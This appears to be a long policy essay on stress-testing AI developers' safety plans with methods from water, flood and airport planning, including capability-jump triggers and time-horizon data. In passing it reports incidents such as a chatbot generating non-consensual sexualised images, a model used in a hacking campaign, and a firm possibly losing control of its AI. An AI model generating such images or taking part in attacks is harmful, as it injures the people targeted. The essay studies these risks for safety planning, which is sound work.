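A search has less protection against mistakes in the model's structure. When the AI Futures Project changed how it represented automated research in 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved by three to five years, more than new evidence had moved it. An analyst who varied the old version's inputs would not have found this. In August the group tried three ways of anchoring the model: the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up engineers, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, though it admitted it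 might have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. The surprise in November suggests that the agreement was weak evidence that the dates were right.

Running a plan through several models built on different principles would be safer. One candidate is *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, which connects AI progress to investment, automation and economic growth. METR's model and the AI Futures Model leave out the wider economy's effects on AI progress. *GATE* also lets users test policy interventions, which makes it more like the simulations that water planners use.

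Analysts have begun to use these models to judge policies. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that cutting a project's research computing tenfold would slow the period of fastest progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Suppose a developer would otherwise go from one threshold to the next in two months, and needs 12 months to finish its safeguards. The cut would give it 12 months on the central estimate, but only seven at the low end and 16 at the high end. Larsen attributes most of this uncertainty to not knowing how fast AI software is improving today, so better data on that rate would narrow the range considerably.

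The models still cover only part of what a safety plan needs. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. A safety plan is largely a set of promises to slow down under certain conditions, so an analyst would have to add those promises to the model, along with evaluations, safeguards and attackers. An analyst could do this, for example by using arrival dates from several progress models in place of the invented range of 7 to 23 months in the earlier exposure formula. The result would probably be good enough to search, though its failure counts would still be unreliable.

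### How the spread of runs changes the result

Analysts also have to decide how to spread their runs across each range. They usually spread them evenly and vary each input independently, to avoid favouring anyone's forecast. Researchers call this approach "scenario-neutral", but Quinn and colleagues (2020) argue in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* that it is not neutral.

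They studied the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of people and organisations hold rights to the water and older rights take priority. They ran the same planning problem with four sets of futures. The first set spread conditions evenly around recent history, the second came from climate projections, and the third came from reconstructions of the distant past. The fourth spread conditions evenly across a range wide enough to contain the other three.

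For each set, they used a sensitivity analysis, which divides the variation in water shortages among the inputs that caused it. An input that varies more in one set than in another will tend to look more important there, even though the river works the same way in both. The most important factors and the ranking of users by robustness differed between sets. Eos's *Different models, different answers in water resource planning* (2020) reports that the choice of factors to monitor could "vary starkly" between sets.

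The same thing can happen with one input and simple arithmetic. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every 2 to 12 months, and an analyst spreads the runs evenly across that range. Doubling times under 4 months cover 2 of the 10 months in the range, so they make up 20% of the runs. A second analyst describes the same range as one to six doublings a year and spreads the runs evenly across that. Doubling every 4 months is three doublings a year, so the faster runs now cover three-fifths of the range, or 60%. A third analyst, who spreads the runs evenly on a logarithmic scale, gets 39%.

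The analysts could recommend different plans even though none of them has made a mistake. Suppose plan A fails whenever ability doubles faster than every 4 months, and plan B fails in 40% of runs at any pace because its evaluators are slow. In the first analyst's runs, plan A fails half as often as plan B, so it looks more robust. The second analyst would choose plan B. If a developer had both weaknesses, the first analyst would tell it to watch its evaluators, while the second would tell it to watch the pace of progress.

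The usual reply is to use several designs and report the results that hold across them. Quinn and colleagues recommend that planners consider many competing hypotheses, and Reed argues that people who believe in exploring many futures should also explore many ways of choosing them. For AI, an analyst might centre one set of futures on the recent trend, take a second from the progress models, base a third on past forecasting errors, and make a fourth wide enough to include the other three.

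In the example, the 4-month limit is the same under every design, because it depends on how plan A works and not on how many runs fall on either side. The failure counts change with the design, and so does any ranking based on them. But the analysts have still learned that plan A is the better choice only if the chance of such fast progress is below 40%.

Using several designs can't correct an error in the simulation they all share, and it doesn't settle whose failures count. Hadjimichael (2026), in *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, ran Colorado's own water allocation model through hundreds of thousands of scenarios. The main cause of shortages varied between water users, and for a single user it could differ between mild and severe shortages. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of applying one developer's results to another, or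 of assuming that a week of exposure and a year of it have the same cause.

### Scenario scrutiny

Some tests need no simulation. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should write out a plausible future in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next. Scenario planners explore many futures, whereas the aim here is to check one plan. The group gives examples of six weaknesses that the exercise can expose:

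- A slogan with nothing behind it, such as a call for democratic, multinational AI development from someone who can't describe how it would work.
- A bad analogy. Governments retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but advanced AI might also do the jobs that people retrain for.
- A goal with no next step, such as beating China to advanced AI without any idea of what to do with the lead.
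- An actor who ignores their own interests, such as a government that keeps to a treaty it would gain by breaking.
- An inconsistency. In one draft, the group had the United States and China agree to a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it.
- A policy that misses the main problem. Liability law might prevent some risky releases, but it does little in a scenario where a company is racing a rival and may be losing control of its own AI.

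The inconsistency is the best evidence that the method works, because it led the group to change its plan. The writers added an earlier crash programme to develop verification technology and made it a higher priority in their real recommendations.

The method suits safety plans well. Suppose three companies each have a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it relax its requirements after a rival's careless release if the added risk is small. A careless fourth company releases a model, the first company relaxes its safeguards slightly, and the second cites both to justify relaxing its own. Each step might add little risk, but the third company could end up with far weaker safeguards than any of the three would have accepted at the start. A writer would notice this after asking "what happens next?" two or three times, whereas a simulation would show it only if somebody had already programmed the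 companies to react to one another.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks to writing scenarios. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, since a story doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about. Busy policymakers may not have time to read it. Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skimmed over. They may also become attached to one future and overrate its likelihood. The separate underwriters in *Dark Speculation* would help correct this last problem.

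In July 2026 the group applied the method to its own proposals in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The group suspects such exercises are rare because authors could expose embarrassing problems in their favourite policy, and working through a rival's policy takes a lot of effort for little gain. Larsen writes that nobody has publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth.

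Larsen cites Tom Davidson's objection that the deal would let companies accumulate large amounts of computing power while forbidding them to use it for certain research. If the deal collapsed, they could redirect that power to that research almost at once. This criticism is useful, and a vaguer plan would have been much harder to criticise so specifically. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that other readers complained that the scenario mixed realistic prediction with aspiration. Mixing the two seems hard to avoid when the writers want their plan to succeed.

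The main weakness of scenario scrutiny compared with a computed search is that it covers few futures. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 runs failed. Someone who picked five of those runs at random would have a 33% chance of missing every failure. Good scenario writers look for futures in which the plan fails, so they should do better than that, but they can't show how far a plan is from failing or find a combination that hasn't occurred to them.

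Morphological analysis covers more possibilities. Analysts list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values and work through the combinations. The European think tank CFG used it, along with expert consultation, to build five scenarios for advanced AI that range from a plateau in abilities to rapid self-improvement. Giving three values to each of the five inputs to a safety plan would produce 243 combinations. A small team could go through them in a week or two, but would have to judge by hand whether the plan failed in each one.

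### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, several people create the scenario by playing different roles. The AI Futures Project runs one and offers it to other organisations. The group values the exercise because each player pursues the interests of their role, so the story is less likely to depend on somebody passing up an obvious advantage. A single writer has to imagine how a rival or foreign government would respond, and may imagine one that suits the story.

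*AI 2040* drew on the findings and on discussions with company experts and policymakers, so it is hard to tell how much the exercises changed the plan. A useful record would include what each player knew, which promise they thought applied and what they did.

An exercise for a safety plan might cast players as the chief executive, the head of security, a rival and an attacker. The referee announces that an evaluation has produced an ambiguous result a week before a planned release. The players then decide whether a commitment applies, who can delay the release and what evidence would settle the matter. Anthropic's promises that depend on "clear evidence" about competitors would be a good subject, because people under pressure may interpret those words very differently.

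A computed search would miss such disagreements because its programmer has to decide in advance what every promise means. But a group that spends an afternoon on one game would need years to play 1,000, and the result of each game depends on who plays. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that national leaders sometimes act from ego or whim. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always act in their own interests, but wants scenario writers to give an explicit reason when a character doesn't.

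### Replaying real incidents

Analysts can avoid some of this guesswork by using events that have already happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for deciding when an AI incident is serious enough to need an international response. Its eight criteria draw on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. They cover whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether the incident was a near miss. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger escalation even if nobody has been harmed.

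They then checked, for each of ten incidents, whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for harm that builds up gradually. At the peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. No single image would have met the severity threshold, so the case led to escalation only because one criterion allows assessors to group related incidents. Even then, it scored three out of five in several categories of harm but never the required four, so the result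 depended on the assessors' view of the overall pattern.

Gomez and colleagues found related gaps in existing laws. By their reading, California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the weights. The paper recommends that regulators set a normal rate for continuing harms and respond when the actual rate rises above it, as banks do with fraud.

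In one case that led to no action, police in India disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed the first criterion. In another, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this case because AI had not caused the attack. A test of a safety plan should probably include it, since such a test examines whether a company acts on its own warnings.

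The paper also leaves detection delay out of its criteria, on the grounds that the delay is a property of the monitoring and not of the incident. But detection delay is one of the five main inputs for a safety plan, and incident records would be a natural place to collect it.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often a rule fails, and the same people wrote the criteria and selected the cases. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and suggest tabletop exercises with a wider group as a further check. Replaying incidents can expose failures that no programmer thought to include, such as the unfiltered contractor platforms at Anthropic. It can't cover abilities that no model has had yet, but analysts can change the details of a real case. For example, they could ask what would have happened during the eleven-month gap at Anthropic if the models on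 those platforms had been as capable as Astra.

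## Do fast capability jumps leave time to adapt?

A planner who can change course later doesn't have to choose one scenario today. Climate planners often take the steps that make sense now, decide what they would do if conditions got worse, and watch for signs that they need to act. A safety plan made of if-then commitments takes the same approach. It works only if the developer has enough time to put safeguards in place between seeing the sign and needing them, and AI may be improving too quickly for that.

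### Adaptive pathways

The water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out the best-known version of this method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in 2013. Planners first work out each possible action's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. A sea wall reaches its tipping point when the sea is too high for the wall to give the protection people expect. As in a vulnerability search, planners can work out that sea level without agreeing on when the sea will reach it.

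Planners then list the actions that could come next, such as raising a town's wall, building a barrier across the estuary or moving people away from the shore. Each sequence of actions is a pathway, and planners draw the pathways together like a railway map, with stations where they can switch from one to another. Some early choices rule out later ones. If the town allows houses where the barrier would stand, for example, it can no longer build the barrier.

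Since a barrier takes years to build, the trigger has to come well before the tipping point:

trigger = tipping point − rate of rise × (time between checks + lead time)

Suppose a sea wall works until the sea has risen 80 cm, its replacement takes 20 years to build, and the town checks the sea level every five years. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, it could rise 25 cm before the replacement is ready, so the trigger for starting work should be set at 55 cm. If it rises 2 cm a year, the trigger should be set at 30 cm. The planners still need a forecast for the next 25 years, though no longer for the whole century.

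### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's tidal defences include the Thames Barrier, several smaller barriers and 350 km of walls and embankments. The government approved a long-term plan for them in 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100, but the agency can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 m. The planners rejected options that were ineffective, too expensive or too harmful to wildlife or shipping, and kept four pathways. The agency raises the existing defences first and chooses between the pathways later. The date of each decision depends on how fast the sea is rising.

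The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten (*Taking an adaptive approach*). Besides sea level, it tracks the number of people and homes at risk, the state of the defences and the habitat for wildlife. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise had accelerated in recent decades and that climate change was wearing out the defences faster (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*).

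The Environment Agency responded by bringing its deadlines forward. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the agency must now adapt the defences upstream of the Barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than before. It must also decide what to do about the Barrier itself by 2040 instead of 2050, and has kept every option for replacing the Barrier open until then.

The reviews therefore worked, cutting the time left for the Barrier decision from 27 years to 17, which was still plenty. But the hardest decision is yet to come, and planners have had decades of notice that the sea is rising. The plan's upper limit of 2.7 m is three times the rise it assumes. Thames planners have most of a century to discover an error that large, whereas one common measure of AI ability now triples in less than six months.

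### Time horizons

That measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI model completes half the time. It doesn't describe how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people do. To find it, METR times human experts on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, then:

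chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 10-hour horizon succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, 80% of 2.5-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

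METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy to measure the best models reliably. From May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the older set. When models complete nearly everything in a set, small choices in the analysis also affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. The data were already thin in 2025, when the best models' horizons were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in that range.

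The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are now well past that range, so this matters more for comparisons with 2024 than for planning next year's assessments.

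The growth rate of the time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Another measure points to faster progress. According to a September data insight from Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the record set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the old rate, but Fable 5.2 came out roughly ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How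 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2. Two companies reaching the same level at about the same time looks more like a faster trend than one company's lucky jump, though two models are weak evidence.

### How early the trigger has to be

AI ability grows by multiplication, so the sum for the sea wall becomes a division. Let i be the months between assessments, b the months needed to build a safeguard, d the doubling time and J the size of any sudden jump (1 if there is none). In the worst timing, a model passes the trigger the day after an assessment, and by the time the safeguard is ready, ability has grown by a factor of:

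J × 2^((i + b) ÷ d)

Suppose assessments are six months apart, the longest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports, and a safeguard takes another six months to build. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in that year (3.3 doublings), so the trigger must be set at about one-tenth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 7.2 months, close to the long-run average before 2025, it grows 3.2-fold and the trigger can be set at about one-third.

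A single threefold jump during the year moves these triggers to about one-thirtieth and one-tenth.

| Doubling time | Growth without a jump | Trigger | Growth with a threefold jump | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1/10 of the dangerous level | 30 times | 1/30 |
| 7.2 months | 3.2 times | about 1/3 | 9.5 times | about 1/10 |

If a developer had set its trigger for the slower rate, ability would now rise from one-third of the dangerous level to the full level in six months, and the safeguard would arrive six months late. A 10% error in the shorter doubling time matters much less, since growth would be between 8-fold and 13-fold instead of tenfold.

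Public models may have already passed the trigger for some dangers. If a model became dangerous at a horizon of 200 hours, or about five working weeks, a trigger at one-tenth of that would be 20 hours, and public models have reached 27. Allowing for a threefold jump, they would also have passed the trigger for any dangerous level up to about 800 hours.

But time horizon is only a proxy for dangerous capability. A model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as dangerous, and nobody has shown what horizon would let a novice make a weapon. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Unlike most real work, its software tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score.

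AI seems much weaker on messy work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong found that neither of the models at the top of Epoch AI's index met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's data on real internal research imply a time horizon of only about 12 minutes at 80% success, less than a hundredth of what an extrapolation from benchmarks gave, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

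Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. Critics have asked whether some of the internal tasks were impossible, and whether Anthropic is far ahead of the companies that published data. The comparison is still a good reason not to apply the 3.6-month figure to every danger. The figure probably suits hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, better than laboratory work, where Active Site's trial found little benefit for novices. An attacker who can easily retry may also attempt tasks with only a 20% chance of success. With β at 1, the formula above gives that chance for tasks four times as long as the horizon.

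### Evidence for smooth and abrupt progress

Progress has been fairly smooth over several years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes time horizons doubling steadily, about every seven months, between 2019 and 2025. By August 2025, there had been no very large jump that year, although developers were spending far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and this was a good reason to expect a break in the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought the extra spending might bring horizons of eight hours by that August, but it did not. The doubling time instead shortened in stages, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110.

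Over a few months, progress is much less even. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds that the time horizon doubles every 4.8 months. Between June and September 2024, the longest horizon in its table rose from 1.9 hours to 6.2. The trend would have given a rise of about half, so the September horizon was roughly twice as long as the trend implied, though the error bars on both figures are wide. Progress then slowed, and by April 2025 the horizon was 8.4 hours, almost exactly where the trend from June 2024 would have put it. The Environment Agency could ignore a jump that evened out in ten months, but a developer that needs a year to notice and fix a problem would have to cope with the jump before progress slowed.

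Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes another fast jump in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months at the start of 2026. Even at today's faster trend, it would have reached only about eight hours, so the measured horizon was roughly 1.5 times as long as the trend implied.

People disagree about whether Anthropic's Mythos models marked a jump, a change of pace or both. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic do not fit that account. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep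 matched the points quite well. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw that evidence, but acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

This disagreement hardly affects where the trigger should go, because both possibilities lead to similar growth over a year. Doubling every 3.6 months without a jump gives about tenfold growth, while doubling every 7.2 months with one threefold jump gives 9.5-fold growth. The disagreement does affect how a developer should respond, because checking more often helps with a fast trend but can't make a jump smaller.

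The past may also be a poor guide once AI does most AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the possible feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than before. Progress has roughly doubled in speed, and a shortage of computing power for experiments has not held it back. Such a shortage could still appear later, so Davidson considers an explosion in ability far from inevitable. Even a modest feedback effect would use up the safety margin. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, ability would grow about 14-fold in a year instead of tenfold.

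Growth in time horizons may also slow. *METR time horizons* calculated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is also about tenfold a year, so it shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

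Danger can jump even when ability rises smoothly, because small gains at each step of an attack compound, as they do in SaferAI's models. In a 20-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% makes the whole attack about ten times as likely to succeed. More generally, Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every unit represents the same improvement. A large jump on one test may be a small one on another, so a developer should measure jumps on the tasks that its threat model depends on.

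### How each approach treats a jump

A developer that plans for the worst case assumes the jump will happen, so it doesn't need to know how likely the jump is. If the largest credible jump is threefold, the developer sets its trigger at one-thirtieth of the dangerous level. But the method provides no basis for setting the limit at threefold. If the developer decided that a tenfold jump was credible, it would move the trigger to one-hundredth of the dangerous level, which at the current pace would be reached two years before the dangerous level.

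A planner who weights scenarios by probability has to estimate the chance of a jump. Moving the trigger from one-tenth to one-thirtieth means starting work about six months earlier. Suppose the earlier start costs $30 million, and being caught without the safeguard after a jump would cost $1 billion. Starting early then pays for itself if the chance of a threefold jump is above 3%. The record is too short to show whether the chance is that high. None of the nine steps between the ten models in the WeirdML table was threefold above the trend, but even if the chance were 28% at each step, nine steps would pass without such a jump about one time in 20.

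In a vulnerability search, the analyst asks how large a jump would have to be to break the plan. If the trigger is at one-twentieth of the dangerous level and ordinary growth accounts for a factor of ten, the plan survives any jump of less than twofold. The 2024 jump in the WeirdML data was slightly more than twofold, so a jump as large as one that has already happened could break the plan. The minimum jump size is the most useful of the three answers because people can compare it with past jumps without agreeing on a probability or a worst case. The developer still has to decide how much protection to add.

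### Remedies and their costs

A developer can set its triggers earlier, assess its models more often, build safeguards in advance or pause between generations of models. The table shows how changing the intervals in the example would affect how much ability could grow before a safeguard was working.

| Assessments and safeguards | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months, with a threefold jump |
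|---|---|---|
| Assess every 6 months, build in 6 | 10 times | 9.5 times |
| Assess monthly, build in 6 | 3.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Assess every 6 months, switch on in 1 | 3.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Assess monthly, switch on in 1 | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |

Monthly assessments would take up much of evaluators' time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's horizon, because the work includes about 1,000 runs and human checks for cheating. Shorter tests would take less work but be less precise.

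In this example, safeguards built in advance shorten the wait by the same amount. But building them takes engineers away from present problems, and some will turn out to be wrong for an ability nobody has seen yet. They make the most sense where the threat is already familiar, as with stronger security for model weights.

Earlier triggers need no new mechanisms, but they cause more false alarms. At the current pace without a jump, a trigger at one-thirtieth would go off almost 18 months before the danger. If the developer responded by monitoring every use of its models, as OpenAI did with Astra, it might pay about 20% more for computing throughout that time.

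It is also hard to detect that a model has reached an early trigger by testing it on the dangerous task itself. With β at 1, a model at one-thirtieth of the dangerous level would succeed about 3% of the time. In six attempts, the number METR makes at each task, evaluators would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing even one success. They would do better to base the trigger on shorter tasks that come earlier on the same pathway to harm.

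A trigger is also useless if people can't agree on whether it has gone off. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's overall estimate, as Mowshowitz summarises it, was also about a doubling, but the range was about 1.3 to 3 times, so it was unclear from the estimate whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could avoid this problem by promising to act once the upper end of the range passes two, though it would sometimes act too soon because the evidence would still be unclear.

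A pause after a jump can give the developer time to adapt, because the new model can't do much harm while it sits unused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If each generation takes 3.6 months and doubles ability, ability grows tenfold in a year. Adding three months to each generation would cut that to about 3.5-fold, provided all work on the next generation stopped during the wait. A 90-day pause is still too short to build a safeguard that takes six months, so the developer would have to start building it before the pause or extend the pause.

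A pause also delays the model's benefits, and it is easier to justify when the developer has a clear lead or its rivals pause too.

### Data on the size of jumps

Developers could learn much more about jumps from models they already have. They could run every past generation, including unreleased ones, through today's tests for hacking, biological advice and automated research, then divide each generation's gain over the last by the gain the trend predicted. These ratios would show whether threefold jumps occur on dangerous tasks and whether a lull usually follows them. METR and Epoch AI do something similar for general ability, but mostly with public models.

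If about 100 steps passed without a threefold jump, planners could be fairly confident that the chance at each step was below 3%. Ten developers could supply that many by each reporting on ten past models. But 100 is probably a minimum, because the steps would not be fully independent. A new training method spreads quickly between developers, so several may jump at once. Anthropic redacted METR's report because it worried about helping rivals. Developers might avoid that problem by publishing the ratios without explaining how they achieved the gains.

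They should also publish how long each safeguard took, from the decision to build it to the day it worked. The six months in the calculation is only an assumption. A developer that needs nine months would have to set its trigger at one-eighteenth of the dangerous level, even if ability never jumped.

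## Does the choice of scenarios change the decision?

How carefully developers should choose scenarios depends on what the test is for. A developer comparing several draft plans only needs to know which does best, so errors in the scores don't matter if the plans are still ranked correctly. A regulator checking one plan against a fixed standard needs an accurate score. Changing the scenarios often changed the scores but rarely the ranking in the water study that measured both effects most thoroughly.

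### The Lake Problem

In 2020 McPhail and colleagues ran this experiment on the Lake Problem, the test case about a town that pollutes its lake. They judged plans by the lake's highest phosphorus level, reliability (the share of time pollution stays below the critical level) and economic utility, which falls when the town spends money on pollution control. Five inputs were uncertain, including how fast the lake clears pollution naturally.

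To get a large number of sensible plans, they ran a search algorithm on a single reference future. It kept only plans that nobody could improve on one measure without making them worse on another. They repeated the search from 50 random starting points and ended up with 4,611 plans. They then spread scenarios across the five inputs in three ways:

- Diverse sets contain four very different futures, with many small variations on each. Climate researchers produce sets like this when they run several climate models on each of a few emissions scenarios.
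- Targeted sets run in a line from the best future to the worst, pairing the worst value of one input with the worst values of the others.
- Uniform sets cover all the combinations evenly.

For each method they tested 300 sets of between 20 and 100 scenarios. They scored each plan with 11 robustness metrics.

| Robustness metric | What it calculates from a plan's results |
|---|---|
| Maximin | The worst result |
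| Maximax | The best result |
| Hurwicz's rule | A weighted average of the best and worst results |
| Laplace's principle | The plain average of all results |
| Minimax regret | The largest regret |
| 90th percentile regret | The regret near the top of the range, ignoring the most extreme cases |
| Mean-variance | The average, adjusted for how much the results vary |
| Undesirable deviations | The total shortfall below the plan's own median result |
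| Percentile-based skewness | Whether the results lean towards the high or low end |
| Percentile-based peakedness | How tightly the results bunch together |
| Starr's domain criterion | The share of scenarios with an acceptable result |

To compare the order of the plans under two sets of scenarios, McPhail and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside its adjustment for ties, the formula is:

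tau = (pairs of plans in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Spreading the scenarios differently generally changed a plan's score by more than 10%. Scores differed less between uniform and targeted sets, which both include good, middling and bad futures, than between either of these and the diverse sets, which can miss some levels of performance. The number of scenarios usually mattered much less than how they were spread. But tau stayed high for most metrics, so a planner would have ranked the plans in nearly the same order whichever method they used.

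### Thresholds and other exceptions

Scores for phosphorus and reliability changed most because the lake has a tipping point. Suppose a plan is 100% reliable when the lake clears pollution quickly and 40% reliable when it clears it slowly, with nothing in between. If the lake clears pollution quickly in three of the four clusters in a diverse set, the plan averages 85%. If it does so in only one, the plan averages 55%. Economic utility changes smoothly from one future to the next, so sets that sample slightly different futures give similar scores.

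The plans can keep the same ranking despite such large swings in their scores. A second plan that is 10 points less reliable on both sides of the tipping point would average 75% with the first set of scenarios and 45% with the other. That is also a 30-point fall, but the plan comes second both times. The ranking may change when plans have different weak points, so that one fails in futures where the other works.

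Metrics that describe the shape of the results, such as skewness and peakedness, were less stable, as was the undesirable deviations metric. Changing the scenarios sometimes changed their rankings of the plans considerably, because these metrics depend on details of the distribution that vary more than its average does.

Under maximax, the reliability scores hardly changed with the choice of scenarios, because almost every plan reaches 100% in some favourable future. But this also left nearly all the plans tied. If one plan then slipped to 99%, it fell from joint first place to last, and the statistic showed a large change in the ranking.

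Safety plans probably resemble the lake's reliability more than its economics. In the invented exposure formula, exposure is zero unless the safeguards are late, so a plan tested only on scenarios where its safeguards are barely on time would get a perfect score.

Rankings of safety plans may also be less stable than the lake rankings. McPhail and colleagues ranked plans on one measure at a time. On phosphorus alone, a plan that allows less pollution is likely to do better in almost any future, so it's no surprise that the order held. But a town has to weigh a clean lake against the cost, and stable rankings on each measure don't show that an overall ranking would be stable too. Similarly, people might easily agree on which safety plan is strictest but disagree about which is best once they take delay into account.

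Tau can also be high when the top-ranked plan changes. If ten plans rank the same under two sets of scenarios except that the top two swap places, tau is still about 0.96, but the planner picks a different plan. McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to apply only to this lake. They suggest testing whether a smaller group of plans behaves the same way, which is relevant here because a developer is more likely to be choosing between three plans than between 4,611.

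### Fixed and adaptive plans for Schiphol

Airport planning provides a clearer example of scenarios changing a decision. *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) compares two 30-year plans for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Under the fixed plan, the airport opens a new runway in 2020 and moves up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports, whatever happens to demand. Under the adaptive plan, it prepares for both steps but waits for a trigger before taking either. For example, building starts when traffic passes 450,000 flights a year, and the runway opens five years later. If the area affected by noise grows by 20%, the airport limits the number of flights.

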